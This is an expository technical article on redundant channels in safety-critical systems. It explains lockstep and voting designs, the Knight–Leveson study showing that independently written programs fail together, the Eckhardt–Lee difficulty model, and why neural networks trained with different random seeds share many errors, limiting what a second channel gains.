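# Redundant neural networks in safety systems: independent failure and agreement between channels

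## What redundant channels are meant to do, and why neural networks complicate it

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving a function more hardware or software than it needs, so that the function keeps working when a part fails. Designers rely on it in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and industrial control. They usually run the function on two or three channels at once and compare the results. Each channel is a complete path from input to result.

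Comparing channels works only if two conditions are met. The channels must rarely fail together, because a comparison cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong result. They must also have high fault-free agreement, meaning that their results match closely when no hardware fault is present. Otherwise, the system will keep reacting to faults that do not exist. Ordinary digital computers can meet both conditions fairly well. Neural networks, which engineers now use in such systems mainly to recognise objects in camera images, make both harder to meet. Separately trained networks tend to err on the same inputs, and two networks can return different results even when neither has a hardware fault.

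### Comparing two channels, voting among three

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) uses two channels and a comparator, which checks whether they agree. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) uses three channels and a voter, which selects the system's result from theirs, normally by majority. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that DMR detects errors, while TMR masks them. A mismatch between two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, so recovery has to come from outside, usually through a reset, though one encryption circuit in the survey holds its last output until its two copies match again. With three channels, two healthy ones outvote the faulty one and the system keeps running. TMR requires a third copy of everything, so designers short of power, money or space often use two, as Antmicro's *Dual core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) points out.

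Lockstep processors are DMR inside a single chip. Two identical processor cores run the same program on the same inputs while a comparator checks one against the other. Microchip's *Dual Core Lockstep* describes a design in which any mismatch resets the processor directly, bypassing the unit that handles ordinary errors. The company's *CPU Dual Core Lockstep Comparator Error* explains that a processor in that state can't be relied on to do anything, including run an error routine.

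Intel's *Nios® V Processor* (2025) describes a more careful version. Its comparator checks the outputs at every clock cycle, and one core runs two cycles behind the other, so that a disturbance hitting both at once affects them at different points in the program. Intel also duplicates the comparator, a sensible precaution since a single comparator or voter can itself fail and take the whole system down.

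A reset is safe only if the system can tolerate a brief interruption. Each reset also reduces availability, the share of time in which the system is working. Arm's *Error correlation prediction for lockstep processors in safety critical systems* proposes reducing this downtime by predicting, from the pattern of mismatched outputs, whether the error is soft (a passing upset) or hard (lasting damage). After a soft error, the processor can skip the diagnostics and restart. In *A Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) ARM® Cortex®-R5 Processor*, Iturbe, Venu and colleagues instead added a third core so that the processor keeps working through the fault.

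All of these designs assume that healthy channels match bit for bit. In older flight-control systems, healthy channels often differed a little because their computers ran on separate clocks and read the sensors at slightly different moments. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA guide, describes the usual remedy, which is to pass on the middle of the three values. If only one channel is faulty, the middle value is acceptable because it either comes from a healthy channel or lies between the values of two healthy ones. But it does not show which channel has failed, so the designer must also set a threshold for how far a channel may deviate. A tighter threshold misses fewer faults but causes more false alarms, and Butler calls the choice "fundamentally a trial-and-error process". The guide firmly favors exact matching.

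### Faults that copies catch and faults that copies share

How much a second channel helps depends on what goes wrong. A random hardware fault is a physical defect or upset that corrupts a computation, such as a memory cell stuck at one or a bit that flips when a radiation particle strikes the chip. Saxena (2021), in slides on automotive safety, divides these faults into transient, intermittent and permanent, and distinguishes them from systematic faults, which arise in design or manufacturing.

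Identical copies are a good defence against random hardware faults. If a particle strikes one core, the other is unaffected, so their outputs differ and the comparator flags the difference. This works for neural networks too. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) presents a neural-network accelerator for satellites that runs as a DMR pair for safety-critical tasks. For tasks that can tolerate occasional errors, it uses the duplicate circuits to increase throughput.

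Identical copies don't protect against a design fault, because both run the same bug and the comparator detects no disagreement. Engineers call the failure of several channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Butler's examples also include compiler errors, lightning and a shared power supply. The standard remedy is diverse redundancy, in which several channels perform the same function but are made different so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which the backup systems were of the same kind as the primary ones and failed in the same way. Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023) note in *Efficient diverse redundant DNNs for autonomous driving* that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires diverse redundancy at its highest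 integrity level. Deciding how different the channels must be is harder, since even programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs.

Neural networks add another kind of failure, misprediction, in which a trained network gives a wrong result even though its hardware and code are working as designed. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a highway for a runway during an aircraft's camera-guided approach. A second copy of the same network, given the same image, would make the same error.

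CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the Australian research agency's catalogue of design patterns, recommends redundant AI components, such as two brake controllers, to deal with "highly uncertain AI components". If the two components are copies of one trained network and receive the same input, the second copy protects against broken hardware but does not reduce the uncertainty. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) uses identical classifiers only to confirm that a calculation ran correctly. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* likewise lists random hardware faults and mispredictions as separate problems for redundancy to address.

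### What "stochastic" means for a trained network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, such as "runway" or "road". Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. The training program starts with random weights, runs labelled examples through the formula, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, engineers normally freeze the weights and install the network.

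Safety engineers are used to software with written requirements, from which someone else derives tests that the program passes or fails. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) write that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is by nature stochastic and dependent on its training data, and that both properties conflict with current functional safety standards. Much of the later work at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center starts from this conflict. The paper proposes using redundant, diverse networks to reconcile deep learning with the standards.

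The word "stochastic" covers at least three different things here, and a redundant design has to treat each of them differently.

The first source of randomness is training. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, and a single number, the random seed, determines both. Training the same network twice with different seeds produces two different sets of weights, which may give different answers to the same image. But this randomness ends before the network goes into service.

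A second meaning is that the network's results are right only with some probability. Forsberg and colleagues trace this to the size of the input space. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel can take 2 to the power of about 6.3 million different values. Any training or test set covers only a tiny fraction of them, so engineers can describe the network's behaviour only statistically, for instance as 99% correct on a test set. The chance in that figure comes from which image turns up, because a network that misreads an image will misread it again whenever it receives the identical image.

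Finally, small numerical differences can arise at run time. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Different chips, or different software libraries on the same chip, may add the same numbers in a different order and produce scores that differ in the last digits. These differences are usually harmless, but they occasionally change a close decision.

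As Forsberg and colleagues also stress, a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, unless its arithmetic varies or it deliberately uses random sampling at run time. Caro, Brando and Abella, in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, call camera-based object detection "intrinsically stochastic". The phrase fairly describes how often detection is correct, but it is rather misleading about the installed program. Two identical copies on identical hardware can match bit for bit, and lockstep will catch a flipped bit in a network as it does in any other software.

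A neural network can be deterministic, but exact copies share every misprediction, and channels different enough to mispredict on different inputs no longer produce identical outputs. Caro, Brando and Abella therefore replace bit-level comparison with semantic comparison, which checks whether both channels report the same object in nearly the same place, with enough confidence. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes a practical benefit of the same idea. Neural networks do not generally need bit-level precision, so a small, cheap accelerator with coarser arithmetic can check a large and precise one, provided that it catches the large deviations. Semantic comparison does bring back the thresholds that Butler wanted to eliminate, because somebody has to decide how close the two reported positions must be.

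### How much a second channel gains

How well a second channel protects against mispredictions depends on how often both channels are wrong on the same input. This is called coincident failure, whatever the cause, including chance.

Suppose that each of two channels is wrong with probability p. Give each an error indicator that is 1 when the channel is wrong and 0 when it is right. Such an indicator has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Let q be the probability that both indicators are 1 on the same input. The covariance of the two indicators is then q − p². Their Pearson correlation, the error correlation ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and that product is p(1 − p) because the channels are equally reliable:

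ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for q gives

q = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both channels are wrong if their errors are independent. The second is the increase due to correlation, and for reliable channels it quickly becomes much larger than the first as correlation rises. With p = 0.01 and independent errors, both channels are wrong on 0.0001 of inputs, a hundredfold improvement over one channel. With ρ = 0.5, the figure is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099, or about 0.005. The second channel then gives only about a twofold improvement, because when one channel is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time.

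However accurate the channels are, the gain from adding the second, p/q, cannot exceed 1/ρ, because it equals 1/(ρ + p(1 − ρ)). If two networks each err on one input in a million and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is only a factor of about 2. Adding a third channel and taking a majority vote does not remove this limit. On a two-way decision, the first two channels outvote the third whenever they are both wrong, so the majority is wrong with probability at least q.

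*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps* identifies failure correlation as the key factor in how much design diversity helps, and reports that diverse systems have on average cut the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude. If each channel fails with probability p = 0.01, even a tenfold reduction requires an error correlation no higher than about 0.09. The measured correlation also depends on the inputs used. A value measured on clear daylight scenes is a poor predictor of the correlation in fog, where both channels may perform badly at the same time.

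The same quantities give the rate of disagreement. Consider a decision with two possible answers, such as obstacle or no obstacle. The channels disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Each channel is wrong alone with probability p − q, so the total is

2(p − q)

For p = 0.01 this gives the following.

| Error correlation ρ | Both channels wrong (q) | Gain over one channel | Channels disagree |
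|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times | 1.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.2 times | 1.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 2.0 times | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1% | none | 0% |

The bottom row describes identical copies, which never disagree and provide no benefit over a single channel. Higher rows have fewer coincident failures but more disagreements. At a given p, reducing one increases the other, because any error the two channels do not share produces a mismatch. With more than two possible answers, this trade-off is slightly less strict, since two channels can both be wrong and still disagree, which at least exposes the error.

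Some of these small percentages would mean frequent disagreements in practice. Saxena's model of a self-driving car takes in 30 camera frames a second. If each frame requires one such decision, independent channels with p = 0.01 disagree about 36 times a minute, and channels with ρ = 0.5 about 18 times. The independent pair is much safer, with a coincident failure every five or six minutes, compared with nine a minute for the correlated pair. But if the independent pair reset at every mismatch, as a lockstep processor does, it would be out of action almost all the time.

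Instead of resetting, the system can abstain, which means giving no result and handing over to a fallback, such as slowing the car down. This also reduces availability. *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, by Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, reports results on 12,630 images of German road signs for a chain of networks that abstained on low confidence, not on disagreement. A single network got 37.5% of the images wrong. The chain got 7.9% wrong and passed 28.0% to the fallback. The share of correct answers rose only from 62.5% to 64.1%, so the chain mostly turned errors into abstentions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the fallback can handle more than a quarter of all road signs.

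### Why two channels may differ

The outputs of two neural-network channels can differ for three reasons. Suppose both channels detect pedestrians. If they draw boxes around the same person a few pixels apart, both results are acceptable and the system should carry on. If one channel misses the person because of a misprediction, the system should outvote that channel or abstain. Resetting it would not help, because the restarted network would miss the same person in the same image. If the channel misses the person because a bit flipped in its memory, the system should reset it.

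A bit-level comparator responds the same way to all three. Semantic comparison removes most of the harmless mismatches but may also hide some real faults. If a damaged circuit shifts a box by three pixels, the shift is treated as normal variation, and the circuit may stay in service until it causes a worse error. Butler describes the same hazard in flight computers that vote by middle value, where a dead channel can go unnoticed for a long time if its frozen output lies between two healthy ones.

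Because a deterministic network gives the same result for the same image and arithmetic, running a channel again can help distinguish a misprediction from a hardware fault. If the result changes, the likely cause is a transient hardware fault. If it stays the same, the cause may be a misprediction or permanent hardware damage, which can also repeat the same error. Telling these two apart requires testing the hardware or running a second copy of the same network on other hardware.

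## Twenty-seven programs written separately: the 1986 test of independent failure

Engineers faced correlated errors in ordinary software long before they used neural networks. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming to avoid the bugs that identical copies share. N teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority result. Analysts usually assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently, with an error correlation ρ of zero.

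By the mid-1980s Airbus was running two separately written programs in the flap and slat controls of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was doing the same in signalling. There was little evidence for the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experiments had either taken it for granted or found some shared errors without being designed to test it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested it directly.

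### One specification, 27 programs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task, from an aerospace company, was a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other.

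Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and judged the results against a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure. All the programs had to use a supplied function to compare decimal numbers, so that rounding differences would not look like failures.

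The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average was about 700 failures per program. But different programs sometimes failed on the same inputs.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
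| 8 | 2 |

In total, two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs. Some overlap would occur by chance even if the versions failed independently. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), which Knight and Leveson call P₀. The chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × (the sum of pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all versions)

and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives. The observed number is ten times as high. Knight and Leveson put the excess at 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

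Students at different universities also wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of those.

On average across all 351 pairs, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, which corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.02. Even this small correlation cuts the gain from adding a second version from a factor of about 1,400 to about 54.

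### Shared faults and hard inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That is valid in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of the points, and forgot that the points are in line both when the angle is 0 and when it is 180 degrees.

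Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Programs with different faults could also fail on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently unrelated errors that caused correlated failures, because some special cases in the input caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. Searching the programs for identical bugs would therefore have missed some causes of the correlated failures.

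These findings support the explanation Knight and Leveson favoured from the start, that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, so that the faults left in a finished program are disproportionately shared ones. Both effects could be present, and both would make the programs more likely to fail on the same inputs.

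### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as they practised it. In their view, the programmers were too inexperienced, the testing was inadequate, and the six-page specification left too little room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson answered these points one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

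Knight and Leveson accepted that using students was a limitation, but pointed out that the UCLA experiments had done the same. They also doubted that professionals' mistakes would be less alike. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures correlated with those of a student with none. That is a single case, and Shape of Code notes that later studies found much lower error rates. This suggests that using students did raise the number of failures, but a lower failure rate does not imply a lower correlation.

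Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 test cases were only an entry requirement for the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own programs. They said the specification was short because it left out algorithms, to give the programmers more freedom. The 64-page specification in a later UCLA experiment prescribed many of the algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

An ambiguous sentence in a shared specification can also mislead every team in the same way. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after the earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they attributed none of the common faults to it. The specification is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, though they did not test this by giving different groups different specifications.

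Their best answer to the critics was replication. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions, using a development method close to UCLA's. Kelly took part, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus reached the same conclusion in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces the correlation between failures, but they had no measurements showing that the correlation disappears.

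### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee, working at NASA, had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why programs might fail together even if their programmers never communicated. They treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that might have been written. For each input x, θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. It is 0 for an input that every programmer handles correctly and 0.5 for one that half of them get wrong.

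The probability p that a random version fails on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now draw two versions independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², because neither programmer influenced the other. Averaging over all inputs gives the probability q that both fail:

q = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The second step is the definition of variance. Since a variance cannot be negative, q is at least p², and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Separate development therefore does not make failures independent. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

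Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. Then p = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and q = 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Independence would give 0.005², or 0.000025, so coincident failure is a hundred times as likely. The same p can come from quite different spreads of difficulty:

| Where versions fail | p | q | Gain from a second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, θ = 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 200 times |
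| 10% of inputs, θ = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.025% | 20 times |
| 1% of inputs, θ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 0.5% of inputs, θ = 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | none |

No test of a single version can tell these cases apart, because p is the same in all four. In the model, the error correlation comes from the variance of θ, since comparing the formula above with q = p² + ρp(1 − p) gives ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). In Knight and Leveson's data, p² is about 0.5 in a million and the observed q is about 13 in a million, so nearly all the coincident failures come from this variance.

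Adding versions reduces the probability of failure more slowly than independence would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee calculated this for an assumed distribution of difficulty in which the average failure probability of a version, p, was 0.0002 and no input caused more than 10% of versions to fail. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula called for five. On any input that most versions get wrong (θ above 0.5), adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

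The model assumes that the teams work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that this still allows for a common education or shared textbooks, which make certain inputs harder for everyone. Messages that reach all the teams violate this assumption. In the 1986 experiment, whenever a student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, all the students received the answer. Such an answer can remove a fault from every version or spread one way of seeing the problem to all the teams. Failures can then be correlated even on a given input, and the net effect could be to increase or reduce safety.

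The derivation does not require human programmers. Training a neural network from a new random seed is also a random draw from a population of possible versions, and θ(x) is then the share of training runs whose network gets x wrong.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when all versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

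q = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that versions from method A fail half the time on 1% of inputs, and versions from method B fail half the time on a different 1%. Each method still has p = 0.005, but no input is hard for both, so the two versions never fail together. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, q is 0.00125, which is half the value for complete overlap but still fifty times the value for independent failures.

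In this example, going from complete overlap to independence removes 99% of the coincident failures, and negative covariance could remove only the remaining 1%. A designer therefore gains most by finding methods whose hard inputs rarely overlap, whether or not the covariance becomes negative.

Even that is difficult to arrange deliberately. The designer would have to know which inputs each method handles badly, and how often those inputs occur in service. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, observe that engineers seldom know this. At best they know what kinds of mistakes a method encourages, but not how often those mistakes cause failures. Measuring the covariance directly would require many programs written by each method. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in one set of data, but it came from a rather contrived experiment with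 deliberately planted errors, using 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. In Knight and Leveson's data the correlation was positive.

If method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair with one version from each may fail more often than two versions from A. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because the isolation it requires would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements.

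### What several versions still gain

Knight and Leveson rejected independence but never claimed this showed that multiple versions are useless, and their own data show a substantial benefit. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged over all possible groups of three versions and found that a majority vote failed on about 37 inputs in a million, against about 700 for a single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million.

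The NASA versions gave less consistent results. The average gain from voting ranged from about 2 to 64 times across six test conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. These figures are also averages over many possible systems, so they do not guarantee that a particular system is any better than a single version. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in the Knight and Leveson data, some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

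The money spent on several versions could instead go towards improving one. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three versions of ordinary quality would still be more reliable than one version built with the same total effort, and that the advantage would grow as software improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested the second claim by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting was a factor of 19 with all the programs included, 7 without the worst four and 47 without the worst nine. In the NASA data, the gain was smallest, about a factor of 2, under the condition in which the versions were most reliable. They concluded that nobody could tell in advance which trend a new project would follow, so its engineers would have to measure how far the failures of their own versions depended on each other.

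## The same network trained twice: what a random seed changes

Training a neural network again with a different random seed is the easiest way to build two channels that are not copies. It takes only one more training run, while a second version of a program takes another team and months of work. The architecture, training data and training program stay the same, so any difference between the two networks comes only from chance.

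### What the seed controls

A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. It usually also fixes the random choices in data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images to add variety. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Graphics processors split long sums among parallel units and add the partial results in whatever order they arrive, which changes the rounding. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network routines. Engineers cannot reproduce this variation with a seed, but they can switch it off, which slows training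 by about 15%.

Summers and Dinneen then varied one source of randomness at a time. For each source, they trained 100 copies of ResNet-14, a 14-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images. The figure was 10.6% when only the data order differed, 10.5% when only the cuDNN arithmetic varied, and 10.7% when everything varied at once, so the effects are evidently not additive. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Pre-training under infinite compute* when they averaged the outputs of several language models. Varying either the initial weights or the data order gave most of the benefit of varying both.

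### How a tiny difference grows

To find out why such different causes have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce it. They trained a network twice with identical settings, except that in the second run they changed one first-layer weight to the next value the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74%. After three passes they were 30.85% and 41.27%. By the end of training they were nearly equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But when they repeated the experiment many times, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, about as often as networks with entirely different initial weights.

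The difference spreads because every weight's correction depends on the other weights. The altered weight slightly changes the network's scores on the first batch of examples, and therefore the measured error. The training program uses that error to correct all the weights, so after one step nearly all of them differ between the two runs in their last digits, and the next corrections start from these values. Eventually, one of the network's non-linear functions, which typically pass positive sums and block negative ones, receives a sum just above zero in one run and just below it in the other. Part of the network is then active in only one run, and the weights' corrections clearly differ between the runs.

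A network with no hidden layer does not vary like this between runs. Its error has a single minimum, which both runs move towards, and Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit altered none of its test predictions. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable. A network with hidden layers has many good sets of weights, and a small change early in training can determine which of them a run reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, had already found that runs from different initial weights end with very different weights and make different predictions, though their accuracy is similar.

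*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured how the effect of a small change to a network depends on when in training it is made. The researchers copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both with exactly the same data order and augmentation. They then blended the two networks' final weights in varying proportions. If the blends perform much worse than either network, the runs have settled on separate solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce separate solutions, but the same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Unlike chaotic weather, the runs did not diverge exponentially.

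Summers and Dinneen had found no such sensitive opening phase. In their experiments, accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes. The results probably differ because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the remaining 450 passes, whereas Kwok and colleagues applied one small perturbation and then removed all further noise.

Many engineers now fine-tune a pre-trained network, which means they continue training it briefly on their own task. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks far more stable than freshly initialised ones, although longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. The source of randomness also starts to matter. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimates accuracy on unfamiliar data from how often lightly fine-tuned models agree. The method worked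 when the models' new output layers had different random initial weights, but not when only the order or selection of the training data differed. Two channels fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network also share any mistakes they inherit from it, and changing the seed during fine-tuning cannot remove this common cause of failure.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

The table gives results for networks that differ only in their seeds. The first three rows come from Summers and Dinneen, and the last two from *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025). MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In QNLI, a language model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

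| Network and task | Accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Pairs disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 99.14% | 0.05 | 0.56% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.9% | 0.10 | 20.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, QNLI | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, BoolQ | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |

Two ImageNet networks can differ by a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy and still give different answers to a fifth of the images. Suppose that a network trained from a random seed gets image x wrong with probability θ(x), and that its failures on different images are independent. Over n test images, chance successes and failures largely cancel. If h is the share of images on which exactly one of two networks is right, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds is √(h/(2n)). For CIFAR-10, using the full 10.7% disagreement as h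 and n = 10,000 gives 0.23 percentage points, close to the measured value.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) tested this coin-toss model on 1,000 ImageNet runs and found that it predicted the spread of accuracy well. The model treats one network's errors on different images as independent, which does not mean that two networks fail independently on the same image. On images that differed systematically from the training data, the spread was wider than the model predicted. Some networks really were better than others, although ordinary test images had not revealed the difference.

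Accuracy can also vary widely when fine-tuning is unstable. In one of the small language tasks that Zhou and colleagues tried, the standard deviation over five seeds was 18 points.

Seed comparisons are scarcer for language models trained from scratch because each run is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, so overall performance was again stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared individual answers, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. At that level, two models answering four-choice questions with the answers spread evenly choose the same option only about 62% of the time.

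These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may agree more across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions drew closer together late in training, but the smallest models' did not. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones.

### Independent draws that fail together

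Two networks that differ only in their seeds are independent draws from one training procedure, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula for coincident failure applies, with θ(x) as the share of seeds that fail on input x:

q = p² + Var(θ)

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained 100 networks for each combination of ten designs and three image datasets. Networks of the same design scored individual images differently, but their overall score distributions were almost identical, as one would expect of draws from a single population.

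Disagreement rates make it possible to estimate q. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different seeds. If each network has error rate e, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2e, when they never err on the same input. The measured rate was close to e. In one experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying only the initial weights. The average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. Varying only the data order gave an average error of 33.5% and an average disagreement of 30.2%.

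The consequence for redundancy follows quickly. The disagreement rate D is at least 2(e − q), the share of inputs on which exactly one network is wrong. Rearranging gives

q ≥ e − D/2

and if D = e, then q ≥ e/2. At least half of the inputs that defeat one network also defeat the other. With only two possible answers, q is exactly e/2, which puts the error correlation ρ just under 0.5 for accurate networks and limits the gain from a second channel to a factor of two.

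The inequality q ≥ e − D/2 holds whether or not D equals e, so it also applies to the networks in the table above.

| Network and task | Error rate | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, at least | Gain from a second network, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.86% | 0.007% | 0.58% | 1.5 times |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 28.1% | 7.9% | 17.8% | 1.6 times |
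| RoBERTa-large, QNLI | 5.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.4 times |
| RoBERTa-large, BoolQ | 15.0% | 2.2% | 12.3% | 1.2 times |

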